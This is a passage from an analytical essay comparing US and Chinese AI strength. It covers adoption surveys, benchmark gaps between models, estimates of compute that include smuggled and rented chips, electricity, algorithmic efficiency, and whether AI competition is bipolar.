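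Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, explains in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?* that a plan like this works by "call and response". The leadership uses it to announce a priority, without setting out who must do what or with how much money, and local officials look for ways to act on it because that helps them get promoted. After the national AI plan of 2017, a development zone in Nanjing put 8 billion yuan ($1.3 billion) into an AI investment fund, and a police bureau in Beijing bought person-tracking software for its cameras. Sheehan thinks many such projects are wasteful, but that the campaigns can still speed up a useful technology overall.

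He is less sure it will work this time, mainly because there is less money. Government revenue fell from about 25% of China's GDP in 2015 to a projected 19% in 2025. Private investment in Chinese AI companies fell from about $25 billion in 2021 to $8.6 billion in 2024. The work is also harder than it was in the "Internet Plus" campaign of 2015, when a restaurant only had to join an app to take orders and payments. Fitting a language model into a factory or a large company takes skilled staff, or specialised start-ups that need funding.

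The hopeful case is that Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and other rich cities can still pay for AI projects, and that companies elsewhere will copy what works there. *China's AI takes off* (2026), from Singapore's East Asian Institute, sees real momentum but warns of chip shortages and overcapacity. Overcapacity is an obvious risk when officials earn credit for starting AI projects whether or not anyone uses them.

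The best-known part of AI Plus is a pair of targets, more than 70% by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, but even official Chinese outlets disagree on what the percentages refer to. The Shanghai government's *Initiative on AI hailed as growth catalyst* (2025) applies them to "new-generation intelligent terminals and AI agents" (a terminal is a device such as a phone). CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025) mentions only smart terminals. Lin (2025), in *'AI+' Initiative to Reshape Economy and Society*, applies them to AI applications in the six areas.

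If the target is about devices, China could meet it as people replace their old phones, even if no factory changes how it works. If it is about applications in industry and government, 70% by 2027 would be extraordinary. Sheehan thinks the vagueness hardly matters to Beijing, since the number is meant to show officials how serious the leadership is. But it matters to anyone citing the target as evidence that China is winning the marathon. A later plan, which CSET translated as *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, sets a target of 1,000 "benchmark enterprises", which is easier to check. However, that target counts only showcase companies, while Ding's theory is about how widely other companies use the technology.

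### How much the two countries use AI

Survey results on AI use vary widely with the population surveyed. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports the Census Bureau's figure for American businesses, and Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) covers American employees. China Innovation Watch compares an official Chinese count of people who had used generative AI in the previous six months with an American survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. S&P Global (2026) surveyed online adults in China. CSIS compiles three surveys covering both countries, by Microsoft, McKinsey, and the software company SAS with Coleman Parkes Research.

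| Survey | Who or what it counts | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, late 2026 | Businesses using AI | about 25% | – |
| Gallup, third quarter of 2026 | Employees using AI at work at least a few times a year | 53% | – |
| St. Louis Fed, November 2025 | Working-age adults using generative AI | 54.6% | – |
| Official Chinese count, December 2025 | Whole population | – | 42.8% |
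| S&P Global, August 2026 | Online adults | – | 89% |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Survey respondents (North America and Greater China) | 57% | 56% |
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 65% | 83% |

The figures in the table for American companies alone range from 25% to 65%. Company size explains some of this spread. The Census Bureau counts a corner shop and Walmart as one business each, while surveys of executives tend to reach big companies. The *Deloitte-HKU AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026), for example, covers just over 100 executives in mainland China and Hong Kong, 44% of whom work for firms with more than 5,000 employees. Such a sample provides little evidence about the small and medium-sized firms that matter in Ding's theory.

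The figures for individuals are just as hard to compare. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind because its adoption rate is 42.8%, against 54.6% in the United States. But the Chinese figure is a share of the whole population, including small children, while the American one is a share of working-age adults. China has about 977 million people of working age, calculated from CSIS's numbers, so if all 602 million Chinese users were of working age, the comparable share would be 62%. Some of them are certainly teenagers or pensioners, so the true share is lower, and it could be above or below the American one.

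Differences in who was counted and when also help explain the gap between 42.8% and 89%. China has about 1.1 billion internet users, so 602 million AI users is already 55% of them. The number of AI users grew by 353 million during 2025, and at that pace it would have reached about three-quarters of internet users by August 2026. Online surveys may also attract people keener on technology.

Of these surveys, only Microsoft's applies the same measure to the working-age population of both countries, and it puts the United States well ahead. However, its American figure is less than half the St. Louis Fed's for the same month, so the levels of use it reports are doubtful. It may also miss more use in China than in the United States because, as The Wire China points out, the use of open models such as Qwen and DeepSeek is hard to count.

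None of this measures how much people do with AI. More than half of American employees use it at work at least occasionally, but only 16% use it every day. Citi's *AI Transition* (2026) found that chatbot use in China was also broad but shallow. In the SAS survey, Chinese organisations were more likely to use generative AI, but American ones were slightly more likely to have fully implemented it.

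The evidence does not show that China is ahead in adopting AI, even though its government has made adoption a priority and its factories have far more robots. The United States may have a modest lead per person. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) credits American companies with "driving the diffusion and adoption of AI across the economy". But China probably has many more users in total. Microsoft's low estimates are about 150 million users in China and 58 million in the United States.

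### How much adoption makes up for a six-month lag?

Suppose a country's benefit from AI equals the quality of its models multiplied by the share of its economy that uses them. If quality doubles every D months, a country six months behind has models that are worse by a factor of 2^(6/D), so to match the leader's benefit it needs a share of its economy using AI that is larger by the same factor.

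If AI quality doubles every year, a leader six months ahead has AI that is 1.41 times as good as the follower's. A follower with 35% adoption then gets as much from AI as a leader with 25%. If quality doubles every 3.6 months, the leader's AI is 3.2 times as good, and the follower needs 79% adoption to match the same leader.

| Useful quality doubles every | Factor for a six-month lag | Adoption the follower needs when the leader has 25% | Leader's adoption above which the follower cannot match it |
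|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.41 | 35% | 71% |
| 7.2 months | 1.78 | 45% | 56% |
| 3.6 months | 3.2 | 79% | 31% |

The last column is there because adoption can't exceed 100%. When quality doubles every 3.6 months, the follower can't catch a leader with only a third of its economy using AI for as long as the lag lasts. The same limit applies, more slowly, to the marathon view in general. An advantage in adoption is largest while the technology is still spreading and shrinks as both countries approach full use. After that, one country can lead only through better models or deeper use.

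The figure of 3.6 months comes from METR, which reported in November 2026 that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about that often. Task length doesn't measure economic value, however. Answering an Airbnb guest's question takes a few minutes, and a model that can also work on a program for two days isn't much better at it. If value grew with the square root of task length, it would double every 7.2 months, as in the middle row of the table. The square root is an arbitrary choice, but it shows how much the doubling time for value depends on the link between value and task length, which nobody has measured well.

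Companies' buying choices suggest that for many uses a better model adds little value. Edelman says that some American companies privately admit to running Chinese open models, despite misgivings, because these cost about 5% as much and the work isn't very complex. For those companies, the latest improvements are not worth the price. For finding a flaw in a rival's software or designing a drug, however, a slightly better model might succeed where the older one fails completely, and wide use of the older one would then be no substitute.

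These purchases also contradict the example's assumption that each country uses its own models. When an American company runs Qwen, US adoption goes up, but that adoption depends on the quality of a Chinese model.

Using Microsoft's adoption figures and assuming that AI quality doubles every year, the United States leads China in both adoption and quality, and gets about 2.4 times as much from AI per working-age person. Because China has more people, it gets about 1.8 times as much in total. Kang and Ding disagree over Japan on the same question of whether the total or the per-person figure matters for power. Ding's answer, that size and efficiency both count, seems right to the extent that poor countries with large populations have rarely been great powers, but it doesn't settle which country's advantage matters more here.

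### Could AI do the work of adoption itself?

Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it can replace workers and so drive its own spread. They only pose the question, but it is the most serious problem for the marathon view, because Ding's mechanism assumes that a technology spreads slowly while people build up the skills to use it. A steam engine could not train mechanics or redesign a mill, but an AI system that can write software, connect old databases and teach employees could supply much of the engineering skill that countries used to need decades to build up.

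If so, the number of human engineers would matter less, and a lead in models could turn into a lead in adoption. The two contests would start to merge, which would favour a country that had the best AI and could run the most of it.

How much time AI would save by speeding up technical work depends on how much of the delay is technical. Suppose a technology takes 20 years to spread through an economy, half of it spent on technical work and half on everything else. If AI did the technical work ten times as fast, the spread would still take 11 years. Speeding up the technical work further could save at most one more year.

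Besides capable models, putting AI to use across an economy requires finding the money, changing people's jobs, replacing machinery and deciding who is responsible for mistakes. Better models would not refill the budgets of Chinese local governments, or directly restore investors' trust in Beijing, which Sheehan thinks years of erratic policy have damaged. Workers can also resist. Taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's robotaxis, and the AI Plus plan tells officials to assess the risks to employment.

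Current data fit the slower story better. Public models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours, according to METR, yet AI use at work in the United States is still rising only gradually. This evidence isn't conclusive, since the most capable models are new and the workplace surveys count any use at all. Personal use has also spread much faster than Ding's historical cases would suggest, with the number of generative AI users in China more than doubling in one year. But opening a chatbot doesn't require the kind of reorganisation that took decades with electricity and computers.

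New companies could get around much of this delay. A firm that starts with AI doing most of the work has no old databases to connect and no existing jobs to redesign. If such firms took business from older ones quickly enough, AI could spread through an economy without most existing companies learning to use it well. Regulated industries and those that need factories would change more slowly, but software, finance and other office work could change within a few years.

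In that case, having enough chips to run all these systems would matter a great deal. A shortage would hold back China's adoption as well as its research.

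## Who leads in models, computing power, energy and machines

China has far more electricity than the United States but far fewer advanced chips. People who call the competition multi-dimensional see several contests going on at once, in which a lead in one does not automatically become a lead in another. They doubt that it is useful to ask which country is stronger in AI overall, because a country cannot easily make up for a shortage of chips with a surplus of electricity, or the reverse.

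### Five races and three Chinese priorities

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the two countries:

1. to innovate, with AGI as the ultimate prize
2. to put AI to use in the armed forces and intelligence agencies
3. to put AI to use across the economy while managing the disruption
4. to supply the chips, data centres and standards that the rest of the world uses
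5. to the bottom, as each side cuts corners on safety to keep up

They think the United States has a narrow lead in innovation and a much less secure position in the other areas. The race to the bottom endangers both countries, so it doesn't show which is ahead. Their case is weakest on the military, where they argue that China can turn commercial technology into weapons faster because the state can combine civilian and military work, but they don't measure how well this has worked.

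Chan writes in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese companies concentrate on efficiency, adoption and physical integration. Efficiency means getting more out of scarce chips. One technique, quantization, stores a model's parameters as less precise numbers, and Alibaba's version can halve the memory a Qwen model needs without hurting its performance. By adoption, Chan mostly means getting developers around the world to build on Chinese open-weight models. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, phones and robots. ByteDance and ZTE, for example, sell a phone whose assistant can operate apps by itself.

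Chan thinks a shortage of compute partly explains these priorities. If he is right, China's focus on efficiency is partly an attempt to use a strength in one area to make up for that shortage.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

On 8 December 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top ten places on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests into one score. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, and the best Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, came twelfth with 47. That 18-point gap was up from 4 points in January, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网) in *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026).

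Other measures have shown the gap closing. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put it at around 3%. On the Artificial Analysis index, MiniMax-M4 scores 28% lower than Fable 5.2.

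A percentage like this depends heavily on how hard the test is. If one model gets 98% of the questions right and another gets 95%, their scores are about 3% apart, but the weaker model makes two and a half times as many mistakes. Public preference votes, in which people pick the better of two anonymous answers, have a similar problem because they only register differences that voters notice, and most people can't tell, for example, which of two long proofs is correct.

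Artificial Analysis also changed its index during the year. The new version gives 60% of the weight to questions that are not public and 55% to complex tasks that a model carries out as an agent. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or by letting them slip into the training data, but not to questions they have never seen. Chinese scores may therefore have dropped because developers had tuned their models to the old tests, but the scores alone can't rule out that the models are worse at long agent tasks, which is closer to Huxiu's explanation.

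The 4-point gap in January and the 18-point gap in December come from different exams, but new models explain much of the change. In little more than a month, the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1, widening the gap from 12 points to 18.

Estimates of China's lag in months vary just as much. Shen (2026) reported in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* that analysts in July thought Moonshot's Kimi K3 could cut the lag to "weeks". A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a lag of up to nine months.

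A lag in months is how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level, so it depends on how fast the leader has been improving. An 18-point gap is a three-month lag if the leader gains about six points a month, the recent American pace, but a nine-month lag if it gains two. The gap in points can therefore grow while the lag in months stays the same, as happens in the model of self-accelerating growth.

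The size of the gap also depends on which models are compared. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to match one American model, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), but it was still 11 or 12 points behind the best closed models on the Artificial Analysis index. The longer figure sometimes cited, 12 to 24 months, is Anthropic's estimate of the lead the United States and its allies could secure by 2028 with tighter controls, not a measurement. Anthropic would benefit from weaker competitors.

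All these comparisons use publicly available models. Synced (机器之心) reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that Anthropic's own charts show three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026, and that the November one scores well above Fable 5.2. OpenAI has also disclosed an unreleased model from November. Chinese companies may also be holding models back, but they probably have less in reserve because they have less compute.

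At the end of 2026, China's public models appear to trail American ones by three to nine months. Graylin's estimate of two or three months looked reasonable in the summer and now looks too short. The American lead in unreleased models is probably longer, though nobody outside the companies can say by how much.

### Counting China's chips

Published estimates of China's share of the world's AI compute range from 5% to 15%. Most of the disagreement is about what to count.

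Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is less than any one of the largest American cloud companies. Google alone had about 25%, or 5 million H100-equivalents. But the Chinese figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Adding the best available estimates of both gives a very different total:

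| What the count includes, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents | Share of a world total of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Chips bought legally or made by Huawei | about 1.1 million | 5% |
| The above plus smuggled chips | about 1.8 million | 9% |
| The above plus chips rented abroad | about 2.8 million | 14% |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents and a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Every smuggled chip has to be diverted from the legal supply chain and then sold in China, so Epoch estimated the total separately at each stage. It estimated a median of 530,000 diverted, based on indictments and press investigations, and 700,000 sold, based on reporting on China's grey market. It then ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions and blended the results.

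The interval is wide because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of all smuggling. Public allegations already add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. At the top of the interval, most of the compute inside China would be smuggled.

Rented compute is even harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts it at about 1 million H100-equivalents (range 600,000 to 1.8 million), mostly in South-East Asian data centres. ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use these chips for large training runs, because long distances delay data transfer. That seems wrong, since the chips in a training run mainly exchange data with each other inside one data centre, and the engineers' distance from them matters little. The American rule of November 2026 on remote access is a more serious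 obstacle.

ChinaTalk estimates China's total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, the same as in the table, but counts fewer smuggled chips and more legal ones. The difference in legal chips is mostly about 200,000 H100-equivalents made by smaller Chinese companies such as Cambricon, which Epoch doesn't count. A separate ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much compute Chinese models need, is also about 2.8 million. But the 90% range for ChinaTalk's count of chips is 1.8 to 4.8 million, so China's share could be anywhere from 9% to 24%.

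A Chinese government speech, cited by a reader of ChinaTalk's article, provides another rough check on the total for legal and smuggled chips. The speech put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a million billion operations per second). An H100 performs about one petaflop with 16-bit numbers. If the speech used that measure, its figure corresponds to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, which is close to that total.

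The 15% figure is from May 2025 and instead measures a share of the total performance of known clusters (large groups of connected chips), which Epoch AI added up by the country where they were located. The United States had about three-quarters. The Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, warned that the Chinese numbers were a lower bound because China discloses so little. But companies have installed a huge number of chips since May 2025, mostly in the United States. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so a national share can be badly out of date after a year. Customs records give a figure in between, suggesting that about 10% of the compute sold since 2022 ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

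Measuring computing power in H100-equivalents makes China look weaker at running models than it may be. Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because they do arithmetic slowly. But the H20 has fast memory and, according to ChinaTalk, is arguably better than an H100 for running models. China is therefore probably at a greater disadvantage in training models than in running them.

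China's largest known sites are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia had the computing power of about 81,000 H100 chips in November 2026, or 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch bases its estimate on satellite images, cooling equipment and company disclosures. It expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

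### Electricity, chip production, robots, money and people

China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States. If all the AI data centres in the world at the end of 2025 ran at full capacity for a year, they would use about 260,000 gigawatt-hours, or less than 3% of China's output in 2023. Local grids can still be a constraint, but China will not run out of electricity for AI soon.

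**Chips and memory.** The United States leads in AI chip production. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and Huawei 1.5 million. Nvidia's chips are also much faster, so Huawei's expected output is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. It has been using up a stockpile of foreign memory, and if it had to rely on Chinese-made memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

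On Epoch's numbers, Nvidia produces about 25 times as much AI computing power as Huawei. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), overstates this gap when it says that even a hundredfold increase by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output. By the same Epoch numbers, that increase would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents a year, nearly four times what Nvidia is making in 2026.

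**Robots.** China installs more industrial robots than any other country, as Kahl and Mitre point out, and some of its factories run around the clock without workers. Companies such as Unitree and AgiBot are trying to mass-produce humanoid robots. Chan attributes China's advantage to cheap manufacturing and to parts shared by its cars, drones and robots. He also says that most people regard the American companies Waymo and Tesla as the leaders in self-driving cars. The number of robots is a poor measure of AI, because many industrial robots just repeat a programmed movement, but it does show that China could build and install intelligent machines quickly if it had the software to run them.

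Alibaba plans to spend about $18 billion a year on AI, while the four biggest American spenders planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Anthropic, which is much smaller than any of those four, now spends on compute at a rate of almost $40 billion a year, according to *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. American companies also earn back more of what they spend. Epoch estimates that China's six leading AI companies make about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

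Research talent is the hardest of these to compare. Ding (2023) counted more than five times as many universities with AI researchers in the United States as in China. China seems to have more strong companies, however. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three American leaders with dozens of capable Chinese developers. Having so many developers makes China less dependent on any one of them succeeding, but they have to share a small supply of chips. Huxiu cites an estimate that OpenAI has more than 36 times as much compute as DeepSeek.

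### Can electricity make up for weaker chips?

If China has weaker chips but more electricity than the US, it could compensate by running more chips. Huawei already does this on a small scale. Its CloudMatrix system joins 384 chips into a single unit, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack.

The Horinger site gets about 480 H100-equivalents out of each megawatt. Colossus 2 runs on about 946 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, and gets about 1,200 out of each megawatt if Horinger has 7% as much compute. Huawei would need about 2.4 gigawatts to match Colossus 2's compute with Horinger's mix of chips. Over a year that is roughly 21,000 gigawatt-hours, which China could easily supply, since it equals 0.2% of the country's generation in 2023.

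But it would also need about 1.2 million H100-equivalents of chips for that one site, and Huawei's entire output for 2026 is 880,000. More electricity would not make up the shortfall. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* notes that China can put up a one-gigawatt building much faster than it can make the chips to fill it. DeepSeek also wants a site of that size, and The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* notes that existing chip stocks could not supply it. At Horinger's ratio, two such sites would take more than a year of Huawei's production.

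The software tools for Chinese chips make the problem worse. They are "bug-prone, poorly-documented, and unstable", according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, so the chips probably do less useful work than their specifications suggest.

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030 if it learns to build the most advanced lithography machines while American companies run short of power. Electricity would then be the scarce input, and China's surplus would be a real advantage. Until then, the surplus mostly means that China can power whatever chips it gets.

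### Can better algorithms make up for scarce compute?

A better training method can produce an equally capable model with less compute. If a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the follower can train a model as good as the leader's current one after log(10)/log(g) years.

Estimates of g vary widely. An older study put it at 3, while Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* puts it at about 6. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds 16 to 60 for models catching up to a level someone else has already reached.

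| Fall in compute needed each year | Time until a tenth of the compute is enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the MIRI essay objects that a few wasteful models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, produce most of the effect. If one company uses far more compute than it needs to reach some level, the next company to reach it will look exceptionally efficient. This is a good reason to distrust the highest figures as a measure of general algorithmic progress, although a follower does benefit from coming after a wasteful leader.

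With 6-fold progress a year, a company with a 36th of the leader's compute, like DeepSeek in the estimate above, should be two years behind. Chinese companies are much closer than that. They may be learning from American models as well as from their own research, or the leading models may not have needed all that compute.

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that better algorithms have been the main source of progress in recent years. Anthropic disclosed some evidence for this in December. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes the later stages of training as well as the first. A reply there points out that the largest models could still have used more, because the pattern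 holds only for "most" of the models.

Horinger could complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Its chips can perform about 8 × 10^19 16-bit operations a second, so the run would take about six weeks if they achieved 35% of that speed in practice, or ten weeks at 20%. On paper, this single Chinese site, with 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, could train a model on the scale of most of the 2026 Claude models if its engineers knew Anthropic's methods.

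Researchers have to run many experiments to find a better algorithm, so a company with more chips can try more ideas. Some ideas also show their value only at large scale. The transformer, the design behind almost all language models, brought gains of 10 to 50 times in large models, according to Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*. A company that could run only small experiments might have discarded it. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. An efficient method replaces compute in a single training run, but finding that method takes a lot of compute, and the United States has most of the compute.

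AI may strengthen this link, because AI systems that do research need chips to run on. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't get much bigger, ITHome (IT之家) reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Companies also need chips to serve their customers, and efficient training does little to reduce that need. After Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it stopped taking new subscribers so that it had enough compute for existing ones, according to Tom's Hardware. Chinese models are also no longer reliably the efficient choice. In the Artificial Analysis tests, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 at an average cost of $1.01 per task, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 scores 42 and costs $5.08, Huxiu reports. Other pairs of models would compare more favorably for China, but Chan's efficiency argument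 depends on Chinese developers staying ahead on cost, and in this comparison they are well behind.

### How the weights decide the winner

A single national score depends on how much weight each dimension gets. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research firm Rhodium Group, compares China with the "G7+" (the United States and its rich allies) in eight layers of technology. The scores in the last column are illustrative and do not come from the report: 2 for dominance, 1 for a lead and 0.5 for a slight edge, with a minus sign where China is ahead.

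| Layer | Rhodium's verdict, August 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | −2 |
| Energy | China leads | −1 |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | +2 |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | +2 |
| AI models | Parity | 0 |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | +0.5 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | −2 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | +2 |

If every layer counts equally, the average is +0.19, a small lead for the G7+. Counting chips, cloud and models double raises it to +0.50, while counting raw materials, energy and devices double lowers it to −0.32, which puts China ahead. None of these weightings is absurd. Someone who expects AGI soon would give more weight to chips, and someone who expects AI to matter mainly in factories would give more weight to devices.

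Scoring the G7+ as one unit affects the result as much as the weights do. Much of the group's strength in semiconductors belongs to Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands, so the United States alone would score lower. The verdict of "parity" in models is also hard to defend after the American releases of the autumn.

Another problem with any average is that a surplus in one layer often doesn't make up for a shortage in another, as the figures for Horinger show. When an AI industry needs all of its inputs, the scarcest one limits its output. For China in 2026 that is advanced chips, especially the memory in them. For the United States and its allies it could be raw materials, but only if China stopped selling them.

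## What bipolarity means and whether AI fits it

In international relations theory, polarity is the number of states that stand well above all the others. One such state makes the world unipolar, two make it bipolar, and three or more make it multipolar. Kenneth Waltz, the American theorist most associated with the idea, thought this number affected how likely great powers were to go to war. By this definition, China can be badly short of chips and still be one of two AI powers, as long as it and the United States are both well ahead of every other country.

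The two states at the top of a bipolar world can be far from equal. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, points out that the Soviet Union at its peak had only about 44% of American GDP, yet it competed militarily with the United States for decades. Lind took an agreed list of great powers from 1820 to 1990 and worked out how strong a country had to be to count as one. Some of those on the list had only a quarter or a third of the leading state's GDP. By these measures China is now a superpower, and on most of them it is stronger than the Soviet Union was. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but lack the armed forces to qualify, while India and Russia fall far short on military spending.

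That makes the world bipolar in general, but AI may not be, since a superpower could have mediocre AI. Rivalry isn't enough to make two states the poles either. India and Pakistan are rivals, but neither is far more powerful than the rest of the world's states. Bipolarity also differs from a division into two blocs. Europe in 1914 had two opposing alliances but more than two great powers. A market duopoly is different too. If OpenAI and Anthropic came to sell nearly all the world's AI services, the market would be a duopoly, but AI would be unipolar among states because both companies are American.

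### Kahl's argument, step by step

Kahl made his case for asymmetric AI bipolarity in Foreign Affairs in January 2026. It has five steps:

1. The two countries compete in several domains, including models, computing infrastructure, the technology that other countries use, and AI in machines.
2. A lead in one domain does not automatically bring a lead in the others.
3. The United States is narrowly ahead in models and far ahead in compute.
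4. China is well placed to lead in spreading cheaper technology abroad and in putting AI into factories, machines and infrastructure.
5. Each country therefore probably ends up ahead in different parts of AI, and neither wins outright.

Kahl thinks Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China made this outcome more likely, because "good enough" chips help Chinese companies with the work in step 4. *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025) discusses how AI could strengthen an existing division in which the United States dominates global services such as finance and China dominates manufacturing. China installed about 300,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined, while the United States installed about 35,000.

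The argument depends mostly on step 2, and on the word "automatically". A lead in models might not spread to factories by itself, but it could if AI became good enough to design production lines, control robots and train the people who work with them. China's strength in manufacturing could also close the gap in compute, if its manufacturers learned to make advanced chips in large numbers. Either development would refute Kahl's forecast, and so would a decisive strategic advantage for one side.

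The forecast would also fail if China fell back to the level of the other countries behind the United States. In January Kahl wrote that the best American and Chinese models hardly differed for drafting text, routine coding or customer-service chatbots. That is probably still true, but the American lead on harder tasks grew in the autumn.

Späth agrees that only two countries are in contention but draws nearly the opposite conclusion. He thinks AI is "first-past-the-post" for those two, so being ahead in models and compute could decide who dominates. A race can take place within a two-power structure, as the race to the Moon did. Evidence that two countries are far ahead today therefore supports only half of Kahl's view, because he also predicts that neither will pull away from the other.

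### Only models pass both tests

A field is bipolar only if the second power is within reach of the first and the third is far behind the second. The compute shares below come from Kahl, who put the United States at 75% and China at 15% in November 2025, then at 70% and 10% two months later. The two US figures aren't quite comparable, because the 75% includes all chips located in the United States and the 70% includes only compute that American companies control.

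| Dimension | United States | China | Others | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models released in 2025 | 50 | 30 | South Korea 5 | Two powers |
| Best public models | In the lead | Three to nine months behind | France's Mistral and Canada's Cohere behind both | Two powers |
| AI compute | 70–75% | 10–15% | 10–20% between them | United States alone |
| Industrial robots installed in 2024 | About 35,000 | About 300,000 | Fewer than China, even with the US included | China alone |
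| Rare-earth refining | Little | About 90% | Little | China alone |
| Making the most advanced chips | Little | Little | Taiwan, nearly all | Taiwan alone |

China has between a seventh and a fifth of America's compute, and the United States installs about an eighth as many robots as China. Both ratios are below the quarter or third of the leader's GDP that some of Lind's great powers had, although a threshold for a whole economy may not suit a single input. If AI as a whole is bipolar, it is because the United States has a large lead in compute and China has one in robot installations.

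That holds only if both contests matter. Someone who believes that compute decides almost everything would read the table as evidence of American unipolarity. The best reply is that China makes the second-best models despite its small share of compute. Goujon and colleagues also warn against "AI stack myopia", a fixation on whatever gives the United States its lead today. But the case for unipolarity would strengthen if AI systems took over more of the research, because a country with five times the chips could run five times as many of those systems.

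The gap between China and the countries behind it is clearer. *The AI Divide* (Winter-Levy and Leicht, 2026) reports that the United States and China together employ 70% of the world's top machine-learning researchers, hold 90% of global computing power and attract more than twice as much AI investment as all other countries combined. These totals show how far behind the other countries are, but not how the two leaders compare, since a combined share of 90% could be split 85% to 5%.

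### Why the effective number of powers misleads

It is tempting to replace both tests with a single number. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each company's share and adding up the squares. Dividing 1 by that sum gives an "effective number" of competitors, and the same calculation works for countries:

effective number = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Two countries with half each score 2. The second and third rows below use Kahl's two pairs of compute shares, plus invented small countries to bring the total to 100%.

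| Shares | Sum of squares | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 0.500 | 2.0 |
| 75%, 15%, and five of 2% | 0.587 | 1.7 |
| 70%, 10%, and ten of 2% | 0.504 | 2.0 |
| 70%, and thirty of 1% | 0.493 | 2.0 |
| 69%, 31% (American and Soviet GDP at the Soviet peak) | 0.576 | 1.7 |

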